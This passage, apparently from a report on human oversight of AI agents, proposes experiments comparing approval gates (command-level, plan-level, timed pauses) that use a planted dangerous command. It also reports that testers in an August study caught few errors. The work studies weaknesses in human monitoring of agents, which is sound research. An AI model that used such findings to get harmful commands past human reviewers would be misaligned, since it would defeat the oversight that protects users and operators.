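Most of this evidence compares a gate with no gate, or a person with a machine. Researchers would have to compare different ways of making a system wait to find out whether the wait helps people understand what the system is doing or only delays it. They could repeat the August experiment with some testers approving single commands, some approving whole plans, and some writing down what they expected a command to do before approving it. All of them would face the same planted danger. Each group would need about 130 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 14 to 28 per cent, so an experiment with 1,053 testers could have eight groups.

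One group should get only extra time, for example through an "approve" button that stays inactive for ten seconds. If these testers caught no more dangerous commands than testers who had no pause, delay alone would be useless, and any improvement from the other gates would have to come from what people saw or did during the pause. Afterwards, the researchers could show everyone the dangerous command alone and ask what it does. Testers who had approved it but now recognised the danger had not been paying attention, while those who still saw nothing wrong lacked knowledge that a pause could not have given them.

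Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards that would help judge the results. The first requires people to be able to take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. The second requires them to detect its errors. The third requires the person and the machine together to do better than either would alone, so people must also leave correct decisions unchanged. To test the third standard, an experiment would have to count the harmless actions that testers refused as well as the dangerous ones they caught. The August testers did badly by the second standard, and by the third they improved on the automatic check by six commands out of 1,053.

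The results would be much more convincing if independent researchers ran the experiment on people's real projects, with planted commands that could do no damage. A single session also can't show whether reviewers keep their skill. To find out, employers would have to randomly assign staff either to review agents' work closely or to leave it to an automatic check, and test both groups without AI every few months. If both groups' skill declined equally, reviewing would not be enough to maintain it, and people would need to keep doing some of the work themselves.
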